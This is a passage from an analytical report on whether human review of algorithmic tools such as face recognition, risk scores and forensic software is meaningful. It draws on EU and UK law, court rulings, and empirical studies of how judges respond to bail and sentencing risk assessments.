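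Article 14 adds a rule much like Detroit's for face searches and similar biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But if EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can lead to someone being detained.

Article 26 separately forbids police from relying on such a search alone to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. Detroit now has a stricter rule, which requires evidence beyond both the software and a line-up. Police in Williams's case might have satisfied the European rule by arguing that they had relied on a line-up as well as the software.

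These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will now apply to the listed police and court tools from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

The EU AI Act may do little about a judge who privately uses a general-purpose chatbot. The Act classifies a system as high-risk largely by its intended purpose, and a chatbot sold for everyday writing is not intended for deciding cases. A court that wants the protection of Article 14, which requires human oversight, would have to choose a tool made for judicial work and require its judges to use it.

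## How to tell review from rubber-stamping

A reviewer rubber-stamps a machine's output if they would have approved it whether or not it was right. A signature doesn't show this, because it looks the same whether or not the reviewer checked anything. To tell whether an examiner rubber-stamped a face match, a court therefore has to ask what the examiner would have done if the software had picked the wrong person.

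### Agreement, deference and rubber-stamping

Suppose a breath tester correctly reads 0.09 and a police officer approves the reading. If she compared it with a blood sample from the same night, her approval is justified agreement, because she would have noticed if the reading were wrong. It would still be justified if she agreed with the instrument every night for a year, as long as she made the comparison each time.

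Another officer, without a blood sample, might confirm that the instrument passed its self-check and that the driver had not just vomited. He would also have approved a 0.09 that came from a hidden fault, so he can't vouch for this reading. But he would have rejected a reading from an instrument that had failed its check. This is reasoned deference to a well-tested tool, and often the best policy. An officer who overruled a good breath tester because a driver walked steadily would probably make more mistakes than the instrument.

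An officer who signs without looking at the slip or the self-check is rubber-stamping, even when the reading is right, because the officer would have approved anything.

Reasoned deference is evidence that someone used the tool properly, but a court should not count it as a second opinion. If a prosecutor says that software found a match and an examiner confirmed it, the confirmation adds little unless the examiner looked at something that could have shown that the match was wrong.

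The same reviewer may also catch one kind of error and miss another. Almost anyone would question a breath-alcohol reading of 4.0, which no living person could produce, but few would notice a 0.09 that should have been 0.07. It is therefore more useful to estimate what share of a tool's wrong outputs a reviewer catches than to decide whether the reviewer is a rubber stamp.

### What a reviewer needs

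A reviewer benefits most from information about the case that the machine lacked. A detective who is worse than the software at comparing faces can still reject a match if he knows the suspect was in prison on the day of the robbery. A reviewer who sees only what the machine used can improve on its result only by doing the same task better.

Reviewers also need to know how the tool fails. An officer who has learned about mouth alcohol will ask whether the driver vomited, whereas a general warning that the breathalyzer can make mistakes gives her nothing to look for. Green makes a similar complaint about the warnings that *Loomis* required with COMPAS scores. The Wisconsin court praised risk scores as reliable but also told judges that the scores might contain errors and biases, which left judges with conflicting guidance.

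The time available for review is easier to measure. Someone who must review 500 outputs in an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each, which may be enough to notice that a photograph is too dark, but not to read a case file.

Reviewers need the authority to depart from the output without expecting to be punished for it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, took this position in 2019, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Even extra paperwork can act as a mild penalty. Some agencies require staff to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval whenever they override a tool. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the tool easier than overriding it if staff never have to explain why they agreed. An agency could reduce this imbalance by also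 asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff agreed with the tool.

A reviewer who has all of this may still miss most errors. Green cites studies in which training and explicit instructions to verify a system did not eliminate automation bias, and others in which explanations made people trust wrong outputs more. The only way to know whether reviewers catch mistakes is to measure how often they do.

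### Why the override rate proves little

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer can approve each output or reverse it.

| What the reviewer does | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides 100 at random | about 10 | about 90 | about 180 |
| Overrides 60, of which 45 were wrong | 45 | 15 | 70 |
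| Overrides 60, of which 6 were wrong | 6 | 54 | 148 |
| Overrides 100, of which 40 were wrong | 40 | 60 | 120 |

The last column follows from a simple formula:

errors left = wrong outputs + overrides − 2 × correct overrides

Overrides therefore reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are correct. This is hard to achieve when the tool is usually right. The reviewer in the bottom row picked out wrong outputs four times as often as chance would, but still raised the total from 100 errors to 120. With this tool, overrides reduce errors on average only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one, because right outputs are nine times as common.

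Two of the reviewers have the same override rate, 6%, but one leaves 70 errors and the other 148. A rate near zero is just as ambiguous, because if only two of the 1,000 outputs had been wrong, a perfect reviewer would have overridden just 0.2% of the outputs.

Under European and British guidance, according to Green, a system's decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with it too often. He objects that this encourages people to override the system, which usually makes decisions worse. He thinks officials who expect a tool to need many overrides should improve it or stop using it. As Data Protection Report describes it, the ICO's 2019 post was more careful than a simple quota, because it treated routine agreement as a warning sign when reviewers also could not show that they had genuinely assessed the outputs.

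The table counts all errors equally, which a court may not want to do. Someone who thinks wrongly jailing a person is worse than wrongly releasing one would have to count the two kinds of error separately.

### Planted errors and audits

A supervisor can measure review directly by mixing known wrong outputs in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewer catches. The reviewer who corrected 45 of the 100 wrong outputs should catch about nine of 20 planted ones. The supervisor should also include outputs known to be right, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

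A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer who misses all ten planted errors might still catch as many as 26% in the long run, by the same calculation used for a tool that makes no errors in ten trials. The planted errors must also resemble the tool's real ones. If a face-search supervisor plants only false matches between people of obviously different ages, the examiner's score will be weak evidence of how well they catch false matches between lookalikes.

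Planting a false result to test reviewers would be practical in a face-search unit or a DNA laboratory, where a supervisor can remove it before anyone acts on it. Nobody could do this in a real trial. Judges could work through mock case files during training, but they would know it was an exercise and might take more care than usual.

An audit of outcomes avoids that problem by checking a random sample of finished cases against better evidence to find out who was right. The sample has to include approvals. The reviewer who overrode 60 outputs approved the other 940, and 55 of those were wrong. An auditor who checked 200 of the approvals would expect to find about 12 errors. An auditor who checked only the overrides would find that three-quarters were correct and might conclude that the reviewer was excellent. For risk scores, the sample can include only people whom judges released.

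Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the machine's. Green lists this among the more promising ways to improve decisions. If a reviewer changes the answer after seeing the output, an auditor can use the written answer to check whether the change was an improvement. This won't help with a complex DNA mixture, for which a person may have no answer to write down.

### Article 22 and credit scores

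Data protection law has the most developed legal tests of whether a human was really involved in a decision. The tests cover automated decisions in general, such as those about loans and jobs, and were not designed for judges.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

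Regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would let a company avoid the article by having an employee click "approve". According to Green, an advisory body of European data protection authorities required oversight to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The ICO's older guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, distinguishes a person who reviews a decision before it takes effect and has discretion to change it from one who merely applies it.

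The EU's Court of Justice considered a harder case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told her her score but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that lenders made the actual decisions.

The court held that SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, neither company would have to give the applicant a useful explanation, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the score was calculated. The ruling partly answers Binns and Veale's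 criticism that Article 22 overlooks automated steps before a human decision.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on that factual finding about how banks behave. A court could reach a different result if it found lenders often approved people with low scores because of their income. The finding is also essentially an agreement rate, so it can't show whether bank staff were careless or whether low scores were usually a good reason to refuse. The CJEU did not need to know, because it was deciding how much the score influenced the banks, and a high agreement rate is better evidence of influence than of carelessness.

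### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber used software to detect possible fraud by its drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, the software raised a signal and two employees then decided what to do under internal protocols. Drivers who had lost access to their accounts argued that these decisions were solely automated. Uber replied that its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated every case.

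The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that reply in its rulings of 4 April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, notes that the appeal court overturned the lower court's decision on this and brought the drivers within Article 22.

The most useful part of the ruling is that Uber had to prove the review was real. The company knew who had looked at each case, what they had seen and how often they had disagreed with the software, while the drivers knew only that they could no longer work. Subpostmasters faced the same imbalance when they tried to challenge Horizon, but the law did not make the Post Office explain itself. Under the Amsterdam ruling, an organisation can also lose if its staff did careful work but left no evidence of it. This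 seems fair if the organisation chose what records to keep.

The ruling does not show that the fraud accusations were false. The drivers needed information to contest them, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court would not let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to an explanation. BDK Advokati gives a narrower account, in which Uber had not even argued that a complete refusal was proportionate and necessary. On that account, a company might still be able to keep some details secret.

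### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22 with new rules, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

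The Act puts the regulators' view of rubber-stamping into law but also permits more automation. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change, from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may make many significant decisions entirely by machine if they inform the people affected, hear their objections, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers may also declare, with Parliament's approval, whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful involvement. They could use this power to settle doubtful cases, or to approve a token check as meaningful.

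Police work under the same definition. A force can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but it must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The intelligence services have a much weaker rule, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. An officer who approves every output unread has had that opportunity, so rubber-stamping that would fail the police test can pass this one.

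The ICO has tried to say what "meaningful" requires in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

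These criteria apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as review. The organisation should also record what the human did. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft guidance on 29 May and plans to use the guidance in preparing a statutory code of practice.

The list covers authority and training well but includes no measure of how many mistakes reviewers catch. An organisation could keep careful records of a trained, senior employee whose overrides raised errors from 100 to 148. The list also refers to the data behind the decision, which may be only the data the machine already used.

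The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, shows how a reviewer can properly consider some people and rubber-stamp the decisions about others. Most employers thought their software only supported human decisions, but the evidence the ICO saw indicated that they were using it to make them. In a case study, a manager sees candidates marked red, amber or green. She was trained to review them all, but she reads the green applications and rejects the red ones after only a glance. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

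Her overall override rate could look healthy because she turns down many candidates the software marks green, but a good candidate wrongly marked red still has almost no chance. Police could make the same mistake by carefully checking every match from a face search but never looking at the people the software ruled out, one of whom may be the culprit.

### What carries over to judges

A judge who hears both sides, reads a risk score and then passes sentence would not normally be making a solely automated decision. Under the GDPR, data protection regulators also have no power to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. A defendant will therefore rarely overturn a ruling by citing Article 22, but the reasoning in Article 22 cases can still help a court decide how much weight to give a human check.

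The SCHUFA judgment makes it hard to argue that a score is harmless just because someone else makes the final decision. If judges in a county jailed nearly everyone with a high score, the score would strongly influence who went to jail, even though a judge signed each order. When a party says that a person reviewed the output, the Uber rulings suggest asking who did it, what they looked at, and whether any record shows that they could have reached a different answer. In a face-recognition case, a defence lawyer could ask whether the second examiner already knew the first examiner's conclusion.

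An employer can plant errors in the work a manager reviews and retrain her if she misses them, but a court administrator can't tell an independent judge to depart from an algorithm's scores more often. Unlike the manager, though, a judge usually hears from an opposing party with a strong reason to bring up facts the machine did not have. That advantage disappears if the defendant does not know about the tool or pleads guilty.

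Judges also have to give reasons, though some reasons reveal very little. A judge who writes that she considered the score along with all the other evidence may have followed it blindly. Her reasons reveal much more if she writes that she accepted the two missed hearings that contributed to the score because court records confirm them and the defendant offered no excuse.

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Rubber-stamping depends on what a judge would do with a wrong score, whereas this reasoning concerns what he would have done with none. If the judge was right about himself, he did not rubber-stamp the score, but it contributed nothing to the sentence. Green sees a contradiction here, since a tool that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve one. He also cites evidence that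 people often don't notice how algorithmic advice affects them, so a judge's own account of its influence is weak evidence.

### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He thinks most research shows that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect. Officials can then use a faulty tool and answer criticism by pointing to the person who checks it, even though that person doesn't correct its faults.

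One of Green's examples is Austria's public employment service, which promoted an algorithm for its objectivity and precision but called it a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns. Another is the arrest of Robert Williams, after which Detroit's police chief blamed "a horrible investigation" and said that face recognition had not failed. Green replies that the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. He argues that the chief and the vendors, who had far more control over the system's use than the detective, should be held responsible.

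Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify a tool in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The experiments would start with ordinary volunteers, then move to the professionals who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring overrides, including for racial disparities. Green would ban some tools, including police face recognition, because better oversight would not make them just.

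An unreliable check may still be better than none. The reviewer who caught 45 of 100 errors missed most of them, but left fewer errors than the tool alone. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff had overridden many of its errors. This shows that oversight can work, but not that it works elsewhere. Green's demand that agencies test their own reviewers seems reasonable, especially since the test need not be expensive.

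He also calls oversight almost impossible, because agencies adopt tools that predict better than people and then ask people to check the predictions. This objection is much weaker when a judge corrects a score for a fact the tool lacked, such as a hospital stay that explains a missed hearing, because she can do that without predicting better than the tool in general.

It is less clear that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad tools. Green's examples show officials citing human review to defend a tool, but they don't show that the officials would have abandoned the tool without it. Michigan's unemployment agency ran MIDAS even though it had very little human checking to cite.

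Institutions can also rubber-stamp. New York's DNA subcommittee approved the Forensic Statistical Tool, but outsiders did not discover a later change to the calculation until a court ordered access to the code. An elected council with no technical staff might approve whatever an agency sent it. Under Green's proposal, the council would at least have experimental results to examine, and a named agency would be responsible for them.

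A court deciding whether to rely on a tool should first judge its accuracy as if nobody had reviewed the output, then count only the errors that tests or audits show the reviewer catches as corrected. In the invented example, good evidence about the reviewer would justify lowering the error rate from 10% to 7%. Without that evidence, the court should leave the rate at 10%, no matter how many people signed the form.

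## What judges and jurors do with machine outputs

Courts rarely measure how many of a tool's errors their judges catch, so most of the evidence comes from outside researchers. Some have given volunteers machine advice in a laboratory. Others have compared court records from before and after courts adopted a risk score. In Wisconsin and Utah, researchers persuaded courts to show judges a score in randomly chosen cases. Most of the court data concerns bail and sentencing. For forensic evidence, researchers have relied mainly on surveys and mock trials.

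### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) describes an early experiment on automation bias in a simulated flight task. Some volunteers had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. It was usually, but not always, right. These volunteers monitored less well than those without the computer. They missed events that it failed to report, and they followed some recommendations that contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments.

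A judge may miss something that an AI summary left out, or may rely on an output that is wrong, as the detective in Robert Williams's case did with a wrong facial recognition match.

Other experiments found the opposite tendency. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported five studies in which participants first saw forecasts by an algorithm, a person, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether the algorithm's or the person's future forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. Participants lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who made the same mistake.

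People who have not seen an algorithm err may trust it more than they trust another person. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight, which hurt their accuracy.

Judges usually learn of a risk score's mistakes only when someone they released gets into trouble. They may therefore come to distrust a tool's lenient advice more than its harsh advice, even if both are wrong equally often. These experiments did not test whether this happens.

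There is also evidence of deference outside the laboratory. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes American immigration officers whose risk tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. If the officers had followed its earlier release recommendations because they agreed with them, they should have started overriding it far more often. They overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often, and their supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Judges have more independence than these officers, and most studies of judges find much less compliance.

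### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores to sentence nonviolent felons in the early 2000s. The state wanted to divert low-risk offenders from jail or prison, but judges kept the final say. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) first checked whether judges paid attention to the scores. They compared offenders just below the cut-off, who were recommended for diversion, with those just above it, who were not. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the recommendation, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off is probably its effect. Offenders just below the cut-off were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

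Judges still diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and they seemed to use the scores less over time. *Judging Risk*, which combines Virginia sentencing data with a survey of judges, likewise found that use of the tool varied widely and that judges disagreed about its value.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that the scores led to no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration, though the state had hoped for both. The 2019 version suggests that judges moved jail time from people with low scores to people with high scores, leaving the total about the same.

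Judges departed from the scores most systematically for young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises a score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. After courts began using the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by 12%. In the 2019 version's simulations, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation. The published version found that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

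A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think he deserves less punishment. Scoring these judges only on how well they predict crime would count much of their leniency as error. An override rate also counts such decisions together with those in which a judge misread the risk.

The tool also gave judges limited information. Even under ideal conditions, the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. It could sort many defendants into higher and lower risk, but it is unclear how much of this the judges already knew.

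Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities across the state, though their estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the tool, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with black defendants who had the same scores.

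### Bail in Kentucky

In Kentucky, judges initially changed their behaviour after risk assessment became mandatory, then partly changed back. A study by Megan Stevenson, summarised in The Intercept (2020), found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), a policy brief that covers both states, the share of defendants who were released at all rose much less, from 63% to 67%. Many of those who no longer had to pay would presumably have found the money anyway. The brief also reports that the median judge overruled the tool's default recommendation about two-thirds of the time. A study that stopped after six months would have found a successful reform, so courts have good reason to keep measuring a tool's effects after its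 launch.

Judges may also follow a recommendation without learning anything from it. Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges saw risk scores but no recommendations. After that, they also received recommendations, but only when the score fell below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023), so researchers could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

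Albright argues that the most likely reason is that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the official tool's recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac suggest a similar explanation for a surprising result in Virginia, where sentences for sex offenders fell overall after the state introduced a separate tool that could only authorise longer ones. In interviews, many judges said that wrongly releasing someone had worse consequences for the judge than wrongly keeping someone locked up. A low score may have let them be lenient with less fear of blame.

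Recommendations that make it safer for judges to be lenient do not help all defendants equally. Albright (2023) found that judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations, and that lenient recommendations widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical scores received lenient bail.

Political pressure can lead judges to follow an algorithm's recommendations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

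### Do judges improve on the algorithm when they overrule it?

To find out whether an override was right, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. The researcher can check whether police rearrested someone the judge released against the tool's advice, but not whether they would have rearrested someone the judge detained against it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes they can see. Leaving out the detained people does not solve it, since judges presumably detain those they consider most dangerous.

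The Virginia study avoids the problem by counting reoffending among all eligible defendants, including those in prison, and comparing how it changed over time with how it changed among defendants the tool did not cover. This can show whether the policy worked as a whole, but not which departures were mistakes.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to evaluate judges' overrides of algorithmic recommendations. They studied bail decisions in one US city from October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Cases reached the judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released many more than others. The researchers used this difference to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

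In an invented example, one judge releases 80% of defendants, and 12% of those she releases miss court or commit a crime. Another judge releases 90%, with a misconduct rate of 14%. If the rate keeps rising in a straight line, a judge who released everyone would see 16%. The second judge's released defendants account for 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 of those 16 percentage points. The remaining 3.4 points must come from the 10% he detained, so about 34% of them would have missed court or committed a crime if released. This estimate doesn't require observing the detained defendants after release, but it does assume that the straight line continues. It is more trustworthy when some judges release nearly everyone.

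*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court that banned overrides would therefore lose some good ones. It would do better to find out which judges make them and what those judges notice.

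The result is strong evidence that judges who think they have spotted something the algorithm missed are often mistaken. But it comes from one city and evaluates judges by defendants' pretrial misconduct, which is also what the algorithm predicts. A judge who released a single mother because she would lose custody of her children in jail might look like a poor forecaster even if the decision was defensible.

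### The Dane County trial

In 2017, Dane County, Wisconsin, agreed to a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). A randomised trial avoids many of the problems with court records. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which can be for a signature bond (a promise to return) or cash bail (money the defendant must pay to get out).

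In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and staff gave the judge the PSA printout only if the number was even. Judges in both groups also had a police affidavit about the arrest and often heard from lawyers about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area. The first analysis covered 1,891 people from the first year of the trial. Judges gave a signature bond in 74.8% of cases without the PSA and 74.4% of cases with it.

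Random assignment also gives a neat way around the missing outcomes. These are the study's counts for new crimes, with shares of each group:

| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail, so the result of a signature bond is unknown | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

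The first row contains one type of error, people for whom a signature bond did not prevent a new crime. The other type, unnecessary cash bail, is hidden somewhere in the last row. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showed that researchers can still calculate how much the hidden error changed. Because chance decided which group a case joined, the share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. Each of these people got either a signature bond or unnecessary cash bail, so any increase in one must equal the decrease in the other:

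change in unnecessary cash bail = 52.4% − 53.1% = −0.7 percentage points

The other error fell by about 1.1 points. Judges with the PSA therefore made nearly two fewer errors per 100 cases, but the margin of error on these raw counts is about seven either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data, adjusted for differences between defendants, and also found no significant improvement for new crimes, new violent crimes or missed court dates.

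The judges took the PSA into account. Their decisions differed from its recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they could not see it and in 24.5% when they could. The average signature-bond rate stayed the same because judges became harsher with some people and more lenient with others.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the PSA had decided alone. In the group without the PSA, the judge gave a signature bond in 195 cases where the PSA would have recommended cash, and the outcomes of those cases are known. In another 89, the judge required cash where the PSA would have recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows whether the PSA's recommendation was right. The researchers calculated the best and worst results possible given the missing outcomes, using the other half of the trial to narrow the range. Even so, the PSA alone would clearly have imposed more unnecessary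 cash bail than the judges did.

This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that most judges did worse than an algorithm. But the two studies covered different places and tools, and the Dane County measure favours lenient decisions. Only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so a court that gave everyone a signature bond would have been "wrong" about violence roughly 5% of the time. The PSA recommended cash bail more often than the judges required it, and most of that extra cash bail counted as error. A tool can score worse than a judge on this measure because its cut-off is too strict, even if it ranks defendants by risk better. If the judges' advantage came from leniency, the county could have got some of that benefit by changing the formula.

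*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024), which reports the final results of the full trial, found that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference too small to be meaningful. The trial also found no effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

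Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail itself had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but behave on cash bail. If that is right, even perfect predictions would have helped little, because the judge had no effective way to act on them.

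A trial's result may also depend on the judges who took part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) tested this by reassigning some of the Dane County cases to simulated judges with particular biases and measuring how the estimated effect changed. Such a simulation can show how a trial might mislead, but not that the real judges had those biases.

### Utah, and a language model in the judge's place

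The largest recent experiment took place in four Utah counties. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests in which random assignment determined whether the judge saw the PSA. Judges worked online, without a hearing or argument from either side, using the charges, a short police affidavit and whatever criminal history they looked up.

Utah's judges were much harsher than the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommended. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges who could not see it required cash about 80% of the time, compared with about 72% for judges who could.

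| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| When judge and tool disagreed, who was usually harsher | The tool | The judge |
| Disagreement when the judge did not see the PSA | 30.1% | 57.7% |
| Disagreement when the judge saw the PSA | 24.5% | 51.7% |

In both places, showing judges the score reduced disagreement by about six percentage points but left most of it in place. Evidence from Virginia and Kentucky also shows that judges respond to risk scores but often depart from them. In most of these studies, neither following the scores nor departing from them clearly improved results. A court that checks only for blind deference will miss judges who ignore good advice or override it at random.

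The Utah researchers handled missing outcomes differently. They had copies of everything the judge saw, including the affidavits, so they used released defendants to estimate how similar defendants on cash bail would have behaved. This assumes that nothing outside the file affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. That would be hard to defend if the judge could see and hear the defendant in court, but it is more plausible when the judge decides entirely on paper.

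Imai and colleagues also criticise risk scores for estimating what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would change that. Bail might prevent one defendant from committing a crime and make no difference to another with the same high score. The more harm the researchers attributed to cash bail itself, the wider the range of assumptions under which judges did better with the PSA.

The experiments with generative AI are further from courtroom practice. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs for each Dane County defendant to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its choices, like the PSA's recommendations, would have led to much more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' decisions did. Llama 3 is a weak model, and newer ones might do better. It also had little information, since it was not given the affidavit or the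 lawyers' statements.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a mock war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 federal judges. Precedent strongly influenced the model's decisions and a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not, while the opposite was true of the judges.

Neither experiment gave judges advice from a language model, so neither shows whether judges would catch its mistakes. A chatbot gives reasons with its answer, whereas the PSA printout gives scores and the facts behind them. Fluent reasons might help a judge find an error, or they might make a wrong answer more persuasive.

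### What judges understand about testing

Studies of risk scores reveal little about how judges treat forensic evidence. A bail judge has seen many defendants and can form her own view of how dangerous this one is, but she can't estimate a likelihood ratio by looking at a DNA mixture. She may also reject a risk score out of mercy, which is irrelevant to whose DNA is on a gun. The bail studies record how judges used a score they already had, whereas a judge presented with a result from forensic software must first decide whether to admit it. Judges who override risk scores may therefore still defer to DNA software, and American courts have almost always admitted its results.

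An early survey raised doubts about whether judges can assess the testing of a forensic tool. For *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues interviewed 400 state trial judges about the criteria in *Daubert*. Most said they found the criteria useful, but when asked how they would apply them, only about one judge in 20 showed a clear understanding of error rates, and about as few understood falsifiability. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation could prove it wrong. For example, a single false match in a test would disprove the claim that a program never links an innocent person to a DNA mixture.

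Judges in the survey had to explain the concepts aloud, without preparation or a lawyer's help. A judge might do better with a written brief that sets out the error rate and how testers measured it. The survey is also 25 years old, and many judges have since had training in forensic science, so its percentages are a poor guide to judges today.

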